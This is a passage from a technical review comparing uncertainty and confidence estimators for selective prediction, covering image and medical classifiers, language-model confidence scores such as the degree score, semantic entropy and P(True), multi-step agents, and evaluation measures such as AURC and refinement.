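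The ensemble, which averages the softmax confidence of ten networks, had the best average rank for error rate at every coverage level, but its lead over most of the other methods was not significant in a rank-based test. The top group, whose members the test could not distinguish, contained 8 to 14 methods, depending on the coverage level and the type of task. On two-class tasks, training ten networks instead of one made little difference to the mean relative error, which was 0.485 for the ensemble and 0.488 for MaxProb on a single network at 99% coverage, and 0.365 and 0.363 at 70%.

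The ensemble had a clearer lead on tasks with more than two classes. At 99% coverage, when it answered nearly everything, its relative error was 0.182 and MaxProb's was 0.197. At 70% coverage, the figures were 0.117 and 0.127. The ensemble's error was about 8% lower in both cases, so abstaining more often barely changed its relative lead. This suggests that the lead came mostly from more accurate predictions.

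REG trains the classifier on half the training data and uses the other half to learn where the classifier goes wrong. It did badly because its score barely separated errors from correct predictions. On tasks with more than two classes, declining 30% of inputs brought no improvement.

**Keeping to the coverage target.** An operator who sets a threshold for 80% coverage on held-out data may get 78% on new data. SCROSS, a version of MaxProb that sets its threshold by cross-validation, avoided any shortfall on two-class tasks more often than any other method, but still only 57% of the time. When Pugnana and colleagues allowed small shortfalls, SCROSS fell behind, and they list it among the two worst methods for these tasks. On tasks with more classes, it was among the two best. These differences matter to few operators, because almost every method came within five percentage points of its target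 nearly every time.

The methods differed widely in how much they underrepresented the minority class among the inputs they answered. Pugnana and colleagues looked at seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the data. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods cut that class's share of answered inputs to less than half its normal level. SelectiveNet cut it to 0.375 of the normal level, so if 20% of loan applicants default, defaulters would make up only 7.5% of the applications the system decided itself. Loan officers would see the rest, and Pugnana and colleagues warn that they might come to treat a referral as a sign of a bad applicant.

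Some imbalance is hard to avoid, because classifiers tend to make more errors on the rarer class and a good confidence score should be low for those errors. AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC avoid it by declining inputs whose minority-class score falls between two bounds. At 70% coverage, AUCROSS kept the minority share at 0.997 times its normal level and PLUGINAUC kept it at 1.05 times. However, PLUGINAUC had a significantly higher error rate than the top methods at one or more coverage levels.

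**A guaranteed error rate.** Pugnana and colleagues then tested how many inputs each method could answer while keeping its error rate under a set limit. They chose the thresholds with Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, which is meant to guarantee the limit. The strictest limit was a tenth of the error rate of always predicting the most common class. Under that limit, SCROSS answered 56% of inputs and the ensemble 48%, though the ensemble stayed further below the limit, making about a third of the permitted errors. REG made nearly three times as many errors as the limit allowed, so an operator with strict requirements also needs to check the actual error rate.

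**Meaningless images.** The last test used images of random pixels, which a system should always decline. No method did so on every dataset. The best method, an ensemble that used the entropy of its networks' outputs as its confidence score, answered 22% of the images on average. The ensemble with averaged softmax answered 35%. The two differ only in how they compute confidence from the ensemble's outputs, but the entropy version had a significantly higher error rate than the leading methods in at least one comparison on ordinary data. REG, which did poorly on the other criteria, was one of only two methods to decline every noise image on a dataset of kidney cells, where most methods answered nearly all of them.

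Pugnana and colleagues used one network architecture per dataset and one split into training and test data, so their uncertainty estimates account only for variation in which examples were tested. They also used only neural networks, although tree-based models are often better on tabular data. The tabular results therefore may not apply to the systems that banks and hospitals use for such data.

### Finding errors and finding unfamiliar images

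A comparison from November 2026 confirms that a method can do well at one use of uncertainty and poorly at another. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a Python package for uncertainty methods and use it to compare 23 of them on ImageNet, all with the same base network. For selective prediction, they report the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is roughly one minus AURC, so higher is better. They also test how well each method separates ImageNet pictures from quite different ones, such as close-ups of textures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

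| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10, selective prediction | CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.952 |
| Dropout | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.901 |
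| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.835 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.987 | 0.890 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.564 | 0.989 | 0.887 |

On ImageNet, only six of the 23 methods beat the single model at selective prediction. The best, the deep ensemble, cut the average error rate from about 7.3% to 6.5%. Nine methods beat the single model at detecting unfamiliar images, several by a clear margin. The Laplace approximation, which estimates how much the trained weights could vary, was worse than the single model at selective prediction but among the best at detecting unfamiliar images.

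Evidential methods did poorly at both. They train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, which takes less compute than an ensemble. The posterior network, one of these methods, was only slightly better than chance at detecting unfamiliar images on ImageNet. It did much better on CIFAR-10, but still worse than the single model.

The rankings also depend on the dataset. A Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution over its weights, beat the single model at selective prediction on ImageNet but lost to it on CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation was much better than the single model at detecting unfamiliar images on one dataset and worse on the other.

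For the selective prediction column, Hofman and colleagues generally used each method's total uncertainty. For the unfamiliar images column, they used epistemic uncertainty, which is meant to capture what the model doesn't know but not randomness in the data. A deployed system that used one score for both tasks might therefore do worse than the table suggests. A low figure for selective prediction may also partly reflect a weaker classifier.

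The deep ensemble and the credal wrapper beat the single model in every column, and also at detecting images that are less obviously unfamiliar. The credal wrapper also builds on an ensemble, and represents its predictions as a set of plausible probability distributions. Neither method was better than the other on every test, because the deep ensemble was better at selective prediction on ImageNet and the credal wrapper was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

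Hofman and colleagues also tested uncertainty methods in active learning, in which uncertainty decides which examples people should label next. The deep ensemble again came first on CIFAR-10, but on one synthetic tabular dataset it did worse than a single network that chose its examples at random (0.857 against 0.875 in average accuracy). Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking may change considerably from one dataset or type of data to another.

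Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, had already compared a wide range of estimators on ImageNet and recommended choosing one for the specific task. They found that the best methods had little room left to improve at predicting errors, while more specialized tasks remained harder. No method produced two scores that cleanly separated different sources of uncertainty. Similarly, FD-Shifts had found that the dropout score meant to capture the model's ignorance had no general advantage on unfamiliar data.

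*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, made probabilities on CIFAR-100 much better calibrated but did not close the gap to a perfect ordering. Deep ensembles improved the ordering, and so did self-adaptive training, which adjusts the training targets towards the model's own predictions.

### Medical images

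Medical imaging is a good test of these findings, because hospitals already use some systems that pass uncertain cases to a doctor. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retina photographs. None consistently beat MaxProb. Repeating the experiments for most of the scores with two other network architectures gave the same result.

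Bernhardt and colleagues relied on measures such as AUROC_f, which do not improve just because a method is more accurate. Ensembles raised accuracy on all six datasets but did not consistently improve error detection. This fits the results of Pugnana and colleagues, where the ensemble was already ahead before it began to abstain. TrustScore compares an image's distance to the predicted class with its distance to the nearest other class. It worked well on some datasets but was significantly worse than MaxProb on kidney cells and pneumonia X-rays.

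Bernhardt and colleagues concentrated on in-domain errors. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) applied the FD-Shifts approach to four medical and biological tasks, with corrupted images, new clinical sites and unfamiliar forms of disease. It too found that no published method beat MaxProb across all these settings. The table gives AURC times 100 for two of the tasks. The last column gives results for dropout combined with a network trained by the DeepGamblers method.

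| Task | Test data | MaxProb | Dropout | DeepGamblers with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | in-domain | 6.69 | 5.80 | 3.97 |
| Lung nodules | corrupted | 8.18 | 7.13 | 9.04 |
| Lung nodules | unfamiliar types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 12.9 |
| Cell microscopy | in-domain | 13.3 | 12.6 | 7.46 |
| Cell microscopy | new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 33.2 |

The combined method was best in-domain on three of the four tasks. On cell microscopy, it nearly halved MaxProb's AURC in-domain but was slightly worse than MaxProb on images from new batches. A hospital that compared the methods only on its own past scans would probably have chosen the combined method.

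Dropout alone was much more consistent. Across the 13 combinations of task and test data, it beat MaxProb in eight, tied in four and did worse in one, on corrupted microscopy images. All four ties were on skin lesions, where the figures are identical to the last digit, so dropout may have had no effect on that network. Dropout did better against MaxProb here than with the transformer in FD-Shifts, and Bungert and colleagues call it the best method overall.

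But the averages hide some reversals. On chest X-rays, dropout made every score it was applied to worse when the images were darker than usual and better when they were brighter. On skin lesions, a method by DeVries and Taylor beat all the others on test images from a cancer centre in New York, but did poorly on images from a hospital in Barcelona. Both sites were new and the task was the same, so one successful trial at a new hospital is weak evidence that a method will work at the next.

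More recent work on tissue slides has found similar results. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that the gap to a perfect ordering grew when the slides came from a different hospital system. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests its own credal method on slides from other clinics and finds it the best of those compared. A rival credal method scored worse than abstaining at random, because its accuracy on the cases it answered fell as it declined more of them. The credal wrapper's success on ImageNet therefore doesn't extend to every credal method.

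Segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or tumour, is the clearest case for ensembles. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that the best method was an ensemble scored by how much its networks' outlines overlap. On kidney tumours and Covid scans, it improved AURC by more than 0.1 over the simplest baseline, a single network whose uncertainty is averaged over pixels. This may be partly because a segmentation model has a confidence value for every pixel, whereas a classifier has one obvious value. Averaging the pixel values may hide a serious mistake in a small area, a problem that comparing whole outlines avoids.

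But ensembles aren't always best on medical images. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) cites a study in which researchers moved a vision-language model from one collection of chest X-rays to another. There, simple uncertainty scores from a single model did better than an ensemble.

### Disturbing the image

The image studies so far contain no test data built to make a model fail, like the adversarial language sets. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, included deliberate attacks in a test of a different type of score. They altered each image in six mild ways, such as a slight rotation, a change of brightness or added noise, and checked whether the prediction survived. If $S$ is the share of alterations that leave the predicted label unchanged, and $D$ is the average change in the highest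 probability, their consistency score is

$$
C = \tfrac12 S + \tfrac12 (1 - D).
$$

On unaltered natural and medical images, this score was worse than MaxProb at identifying errors in every family of models. For convolutional networks with frozen weights, its AUROC_f was 0.057 lower, and it used 8 to 15 times the computation. Kalita and Singh explain that a mild alteration can flip a prediction only if the two largest logits are already close. MaxProb already reflects much of that closeness, so the extra runs add little information.

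The result changed when noise or an attack made the model's confidence misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the consistency score beat the gap between the two largest logits, another simple measure of confidence. It also did much better than MaxProb at separating clean images from attacked ones, in which each pixel is changed very slightly to cause an error. Consistency scored 0.83 and MaxProb 0.37, where 0.5 is chance. MaxProb scored below chance because the attacked images tended to get higher confidence than the clean ones. Here MaxProb failed on adversarial data, whereas in the study by Varshney and colleagues it usually did slightly better than its rivals. The tests differ, though, because this one measured how well the methods detect attacks and the other measured how well they detect errors.

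The advantage under noise did not extend to kinds of shift absent from training. An attacker who knows about the consistency check can also evade it by choosing changes that keep the prediction stable, although far fewer of those attacks succeed.

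## Does any confidence estimator win across tasks for large language models?

No estimator was best on every task in either of two broad comparisons. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 estimators on factual questions, maths problems and code, with and without written reasoning. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, used older models but a wider range of tasks, including translation, summarisation and biographies. Scores that measure agreement among several sampled answers have the best overall record. But on some tasks they do worse than scores that need much less computation, and on code they are sometimes no better than chance.

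### How the estimators work

A language model gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so an estimator has to combine these probabilities into one score. It also has to allow for different wordings of the same answer.

The simplest score is the probability of the whole answer, the closest relative of MaxProb. If the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, its sequence probability is

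$$
P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_1, \dots, y_{l-1}, x).
$$

This product shrinks as answers get longer. A three-token answer with 90% on every token has a probability of 0.73, while a hundred-token answer with 99% on every token has only 0.37. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities. Token entropy also accounts for the alternatives to each chosen token. It is $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ over the whole vocabulary at each position, and the estimator uses the mean or the maximum over positions. These scores require almost no extra computation because the model already computes the probabilities. But the operator needs access to those probabilities, and many commercial services return only text.

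Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with random sampling switched on, and check whether the answers agree. Given $K$ answers and a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for each pair, the degree score is one minus the average similarity:

$$
U_{\text{deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}.
$$

The similarity between two answers can come from shared words or from a small natural language inference model that compares them. Suppose eight of ten answers mean "Canberra" and two mean "Sydney". With a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them, the degree score is $1 - (64+4)/100 = 0.32$. A simpler score counts the groups of answers that share a meaning, and the eigenvalue score is a continuous version of that count.

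Semantic entropy uses the same groups. In the text-only version, $p_m$ is the share of samples in group $m$, and the score is $-\sum_m p_m \log p_m$. That gives 0.50 in the Canberra example, 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30 if they all differ. The original version also uses the sequence probabilities of the samples. A variant called SAR replaces the strict groups with degrees of similarity and gives less weight to tokens that matter little to the meaning. All these scores take a lot of compute because they require generating ten answers and then comparing them. The text-only versions work with any model, including one available only through a commercial service.

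To compute P(True), an operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. This takes one extra call and access to token probabilities. Without that access, the operator can ask repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True".

Stated confidence is an even simpler method that prompts the model for a number or a phrase such as "very likely", either with its answer or in a follow-up. It needs only the model's text output and at most one extra call. BSDetector, which also needs only text output, combines agreement among samples with the model's judgement of its own answer.

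Probes, the small classifiers trained on internal activations, need the most access. The operator must have the activations and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. After training, scoring an answer takes a single pass. Neither comparison tests a probe. Vashurin and colleagues test density scores such as Mahalanobis distance, which use activations but don't need those labels. On their own, these scores did poorly on most tasks.

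### Short factual questions

Ou and colleagues tested four small open models from two families on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with short answers. They had the models answer directly in one condition and prompted them to write out their reasoning first in the other. The table gives AUROC_f for the larger model in each family, where 0.5 is chance.

| Estimator | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Llama 3.2 3B, direct | Llama 3.2 3B, reasoning |
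|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Degree score | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| BSDetector | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With direct answers, P(True) was the best estimator on Qwen3-4B but slightly worse than chance on Llama 3.2 3B. The dataset was the same, so changing the model alone can reverse a ranking. Someone who picked P(True) from the Qwen results and then switched to the Llama model would have abstained more or less at random.

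Having Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning changed the ranking of the estimators. Sequence probability fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while the degree score rose from 0.76 to 0.88. Ou and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities of a chain of reasoning reflect its length and style, which have little to do with whether the answer is right. On TriviaQA with reasoning, the degree and eigenvalue scores were the best or within a quarter of a point (on a 100-point scale) of the best for all four small models.

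Their advantage was much smaller on DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. Ou and colleagues used it through an API, so they could test only seven text-based estimators, and they tested those only on direct answers. On TriviaQA the degree score reached 0.57 and BSDetector 0.58.

Vashurin and colleagues also used TriviaQA, along with CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. They scored estimators on the same scale as the medical-text results above (0 for random, 1 for perfect). The table covers Mistral 7B, one of their two main models, and includes the maths, summarisation and translation tasks discussed below. COMET and AlignScore are automatic measures of output quality.

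| Estimator | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K (maths) | XSum (summaries), AlignScore | French to English, COMET | French to English, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
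| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Degree score | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.19 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The degree score came first or joint first on CoQA and TriviaQA, both on Mistral and on the other main model, Stable LM 2 12B. On multiple choice it did worse than plain sequence probability, scoring 0.41 against 0.47 on Mistral and 0.35 against 0.52 on Stable LM. When the whole answer is one letter, repeated sampling gives only a rough estimate of the probability the model already assigns to that letter. Mean token entropy did nearly as well as sequence probability on Mistral but scored just 0.08 on Stable LM.

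Stated confidence showed the opposite pattern. With GPT-4o-mini, the best of six ways of asking for it scored 0.44 on MMLU, against 0.32 for the best of the sampling scores. On TriviaQA, the best way of asking reached 0.55 and the best sampling scores 0.60. The gap was wider on CoQA, where stated confidence reached 0.28 and sampling 0.36. The best way of asking also changed with the task. Asking for several guesses in one turn and their confidence in the next worked best on MMLU but was one of the weaker of the six on TriviaQA.

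P(True) was close to useless for Mistral and Stable LM. Vashurin and colleagues suspect that the models were too small, since earlier work had found P(True) better than sequence probability in models with at least 70 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, because P(True) later did best on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than either model. Mistral and Stable LM were base models in this test, not trained to follow instructions. That may have mattered more, though it doesn't explain the poor result on Llama 3.2 3B.

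### Mathematical reasoning and code

The next table gives AUROC_f when the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It includes CoT-UQ-ME, one of four versions of CoT-UQ, an estimator built for written reasoning. The HumanEval figures have margins of about five points either way, so only large gaps between them mean much.

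| Estimator | GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B | HumanEval, Qwen3-4B | HumanEval, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Degree score | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| BSDetector | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| P(True) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
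| CoT-UQ-ME | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

BSDetector had the highest AUROC_f on maths for all four small models, and also on DeepSeek-V3 with direct answers, where it scored 0.81 against 0.68 for the degree score. This is the most consistent win in Ou and colleagues' tables, but they don't draw attention to it because their headline result averages over tasks and measures. On TriviaQA with reasoning, BSDetector trailed the degree score by 11 points on Qwen3-4B and by 33 points on Llama 3.2 3B.

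The small models' results on maths without reasoning are best ignored. Judging by the AURC of estimators that ranked answers no better than chance, Qwen3-4B got roughly 96% of the problems wrong when it answered directly and about 17% wrong when it reasoned first. When so few answers are right, no ranking is of much use. The comparison may also have been uneven. P(True) ranked answers worse than chance on Qwen3-1.7B, yet its AURC was better than that of most other methods (0.87 against about 0.98), which suggests that it was scored on a different set of answers.

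The methods rank differently on GSM8K in the earlier benchmark. The degree score scored lower than sequence probability on both Mistral (0.34 against 0.47) and Stable LM (0.27 against 0.35). The best scores came from claim-conditioned probability on Mistral (0.53) and a hybrid of token probabilities and a density score on Stable LM (0.50). The hybrid did poorly on summaries, scoring −0.29 on Stable LM. The prompts, models and measure all changed between the two studies, so it is hard to tell why the degree score did so much better on maths in 2026.

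Reliable estimators were hardest to find for code. When Qwen3-4B answered directly, BSDetector did well at 0.76, while the degree score reached only 0.48. When the same model reasoned first, BSDetector fell to 0.45. With reasoning, CoT-UQ-ME scored highest on Qwen3-4B (0.62) but lowest of all the estimators on Llama 3.2 3B (0.38). The degree score was the best estimator for both Llama 3.2 models with direct answers, but it reached only about 0.61.

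Agreement may be harder to measure in code than in prose. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, while a one-character change can break a program. A language inference model trained on ordinary sentences isn't designed to detect either. Running the sampled programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would check agreement more directly, but the tested scores compare text. Ou and colleagues found that written reasoning improved the average ranking measures by about 33% on GSM8K and 4.5% on TriviaQA, but made them about 2% worse on HumanEval.

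### Translation, summaries and long answers

The best estimator for translation depended on how Vashurin and colleagues measured quality. They used COMET, a model built to rate translations, and AlignScore, which checks whether two texts agree in content. On French to English with Mistral, mean token entropy ranked first under COMET with 0.42, while the degree score had only 0.22. Under AlignScore, the degree score had 0.22 and token entropy had 0.14, while a related agreement score ranked first with 0.24. The same reversal occurred on German to English. With Stable LM, SAR ranked first or tied for first under COMET on both language pairs.

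For summaries of news articles, agreement among samples did best on AlignScore. The degree score reached 0.30 on both models, while mean token entropy scored −0.33 on Mistral and −0.41 on Stable LM, much worse than abstaining at random. But the summaries were very poor, with an average AlignScore of 0.03 for Stable LM and 0.07 for Mistral, on a scale where the same models' translations averaged over 0.8. An estimator that picks out the best of these summaries still leaves the operator with bad ones, so the result is weak evidence about models that summarise well.

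The largest lead in the benchmark also came from summaries. Conditional pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability of a word with and without the source article, scored 0.61 on Stable LM when the quality measure was word overlap with a reference summary. The next best estimator scored 0.25. Conditional pointwise mutual information scored 0.04 when the quality measure was AlignScore, and −0.38 on maths with the same model.

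Vashurin and colleagues suggest using token probabilities for very short outputs and agreement among samples for longer ones. They pooled all the tasks and sorted the answers by length. For answers of one or two characters, sequence probability scored 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the degree score, which measures agreement among samples. For answers of 139 to 210 characters, sequence probability scored 0.38 and the degree score 0.78.

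The rule probably overstates the benefit of sampling for long answers. When the maths, summarisation and translation tasks were scored separately by accuracy or AlignScore, the degree score never got above 0.34, but the pooled figure is 0.78. This is probably because the pool mixes summaries, nearly all of them bad, with translations, most of them good. An estimator can score well on that pool just by being less confident about summaries than about translations. That would be useful in a system that handles both, but not in one that only translates. On GSM8K, where the answers are long, sequence probability beat the degree score.

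A single confidence score is also not enough for a long answer, because some of its statements may be right and others wrong. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies, then split the biographies into claims and used GPT-4 to label each claim as supported or not. Scores that measure agreement between whole answers don't fit this task, because another sampled biography may not mention the claim.

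Claim-conditioned probability was designed to measure a model's doubt about a claim without counting its doubt about which fact to mention next. At each token of a claim, the method uses a language inference model to judge how the other tokens the model might have written would change the meaning. It then divides the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the total for those that keep or contradict it. Suppose a model writes that someone was born in 1934, giving that year a probability of 0.5, other years 0.2 and unrelated continuations, such as a place of birth, 0.3. The plain probability is 0.5, but the adjusted one is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, because the unrelated continuations are left out.

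On English biographies written by Mistral, this method gave a random unsupported claim a higher uncertainty score than a random supported one 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the plain probability. It also came first in Arabic (73%) and Russian (67%), and tied with P(True) in Chinese (61%). P(True) was a close second in Russian (64%), despite its poor record on whole answers. Each language was tested with a different model, so the differences between languages may come from the models.

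Claim-conditioned probability is the strongest candidate for long factual answers, but the test covers only biographies. Some of the benchmark's creators had also developed the method. The result could still be right, but a test by another group on other kinds of long answers would be more convincing.

### The case for one default

Ou and colleagues conclude that the degree and eigenvalue scores "consistently outperform" the others. The claim has some support, since these two scores had the best average rank both with and without written reasoning. The average covers the four small models but not DeepSeek-V3, and three of its seven measures concern calibration.

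Still, one or the other of the two scores had the highest AUROC_f in only eight of the 24 combinations of four models, three datasets and two ways of answering. Seven of those eight were on Llama models, and the other was on Qwen3-4B, answering TriviaQA with reasoning. The two scores are a sensible first choice for factual questions when the operator has the compute to generate the samples, especially if the model writes out its reasoning, but the results don't support using them for code without testing them first.

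The degree score has done well on factual questions with two sets of models. It was the best or joint best on TriviaQA with Mistral and Stable LM in 2024, and at or near the top on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 with reasoning in 2026. The weak result on DeepSeek-V3 is a reason for caution about larger models, though Ou and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek-V3 with written reasoning, the condition in which agreement scores did best. All of these models are far weaker than the best current ones.

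SAR is another candidate. Vashurin and colleagues call it the most robust score across output lengths, and on their question-answering and maths tasks with Mistral it tied with sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability for the best average, 0.48. The tie counts against SAR on these tasks because, unlike sequence probability, it needs several samples and a similarity model. Its advantage is clearer on summaries and translations, where it averaged 0.26 on both models, compared with 0.18 and 0.12 for sequence probability. Ou and colleagues tested neither SAR nor claim-conditioned probability on their newer models.

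Methods designed for written reasoning did badly when Ou and colleagues tested them. The four versions of CoT-UQ ranked near the bottom, as did Topo-UQ, which compares the structure of several chains of reasoning. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, all four versions of CoT-UQ scored between 0.51 and 0.57, whereas counting how many different answers the model gave scored 0.86. Ou and colleagues suggest that such methods are sensitive to the task, the response format and implementation details.

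Implementation can greatly affect an estimator's score. Eccentricity, another agreement score, maps the sampled answers by similarity and measures how far they spread. In the 2024 benchmark it tied for the best result on both CoQA and TriviaQA with GPT-4o-mini. In the 2026 study it scored 0.19, far below chance, on TriviaQA with Qwen3-4B and written reasoning. Reversing the score would give 0.81, close to the other agreement scores, so the 2026 code probably had the sign reversed. If so, neither its low rank on TriviaQA nor its apparent win on HumanEval with DeepSeek-V3, at 0.55, is valid evidence about the method.

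### Questions that have no answer

These results all measure how well an estimator ranks right answers above wrong ones. Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out essential information or ask for a fact nobody knows. Neither comparison reports results for such questions separately, and a good AUROC_f on TriviaQA doesn't show that an estimator will detect them.

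If a maths problem is missing one number, a model might fill the gap with the same plausible number in all ten samples and reach the same result each time. The degree score and semantic entropy would then both be zero, the most confident value for each. Sequence probability could also be high, since each line follows naturally from the one before. P(True) and stated confidence at least give the model a chance to reconsider the question, but if it missed the gap the first time, it may miss it again.

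Low agreement can also be misleading. If someone asks for the capital of a country that has two, the samples may split evenly between two acceptable answers. As Ou and colleagues describe, some of the variation in a model's output comes from the prompt, which may allow several valid answers, and more training won't remove it. An agreement score doesn't distinguish this variation from variation caused by ignorance. A system that abstained in both cases would discard good answers, when asking for clarification would often be more useful.

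The right response to an unanswerable question may also be a sentence such as "the passage doesn't give a date". If all ten samples contain that sentence in some form, the agreement score will be high, as it should be. But the system can also decline when its confidence falls below the threshold, and a test has to count both kinds of refusal. A test that marks every refusal as an error would penalise the estimator for assigning high confidence to a correct one. A useful test set therefore needs labels for whether each question has an answer, and the results should show how often the system declines in each group. Otherwise a system could appear to recognise unanswerable questions just by declining many questions of every kind.

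### Agents that take many steps

Neither comparison covers agents, which work on a task through a series of actions, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. Even HumanEval problems require only a single function in a single reply, and the estimators above need changes before they can be used on longer runs.

The operator first has to decide whether to score the whole run or each step. A score for the finished run comes too late if the agent has already deleted the wrong file, so the system would have to stop before a risky step. That requires a threshold for individual steps and labels for which steps were mistakes. Such labels are harder to get than correct answers, because a bad step may not cause a visible problem until much later.

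Multiplying probabilities over a whole run penalizes length, as it does for long answers, but more severely. Fifty steps with a probability of 98% each have a combined probability of about 36%, even if every step was sensible. A short run with one reckless action could score higher. Averaging over steps removes the effect of length, but it can also hide the low probability of a single important action.

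Sampling has practical limits for agents. An operator can sample the next action several times before carrying any out, which takes a few extra calls at each step. Repeating a whole run requires a separate copy of the environment for every sample, and some actions, such as sending an email, shouldn't be repeated. Disagreement is also harder to interpret, since two runs can open different files first and both finish the job.

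Vashurin and colleagues point out that a false claim early in a text can lead a model to make more false claims. Similarly, an agent that misreads its instructions at step two of fifty may carry out the rest with high confidence, because each later step makes sense given the misreading. A confidence score based only on the latest step would miss the error.

In the two comparisons, the closest evidence about agents comes from the maths and code results with written reasoning, since both involve work in several stages. On Qwen3-4B, the degree score reached 0.87 on maths but 0.45 on code, so neither figure is a safe estimate for an agent that has to do some of each.

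## How much does the ranking depend on the way performance is scored?

When two methods score similarly, changing the measure often reverses their order. AURC, AUROC_f and AUGRC differ in how much they reward an accurate model and how they penalize confident errors. The larger reversals between tasks mostly remain when the measure changes, at least on the image datasets where the same methods have been scored by both AURC and AUGRC. Faults in the evaluation, such as rounded probabilities or a biased grader, can distort the ranking more than the choice between these measures does.

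### An accurate model can hide a poor estimator

Gu and Hopkins illustrate the problem with two small examples, each with ten predictions ordered from most to least confident, where C is a correct prediction and X is a wrong one. In the first, the model gets six right, and the order is C C C C X X X C X C. In the second, it gets nine right, and the order is C C X C C C C C C C. They score both by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a larger area is better. Precision is the share of answered inputs that the model gets right, and recall is the share of all its correct predictions that the system gives as answers.

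| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Precision-recall area | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Precision-recall area, random order | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| AURC | 0.218 | 0.143 |
| AURC, random order | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Refinement | 0.71 | 0.22 |

The precision-recall areas are almost equal, but the first estimator is much better than random ordering and the second is worse than random. AURC is even more misleading here for comparing the estimators, because it puts the second well ahead. The second estimator's model makes so few errors that even a bad ordering gives a low average risk.

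Refinement removes the effect of accuracy by counting pairs. Take every pair of one right and one wrong prediction, and call the pair reversed if the wrong prediction has the higher score. If the model gets $c$ of $n$ predictions right, there are $c(n-c)$ such pairs, and

$$
\text{refinement} = 1 - \frac{\text{reversed pairs}}{c\,(n-c)}.
$$

Both examples have seven reversed pairs, but the first has 24 pairs in total and the second only nine. Xin and colleagues had earlier divided the number of reversed pairs by $n^2$, which gives 0.07 in both cases despite this difference.

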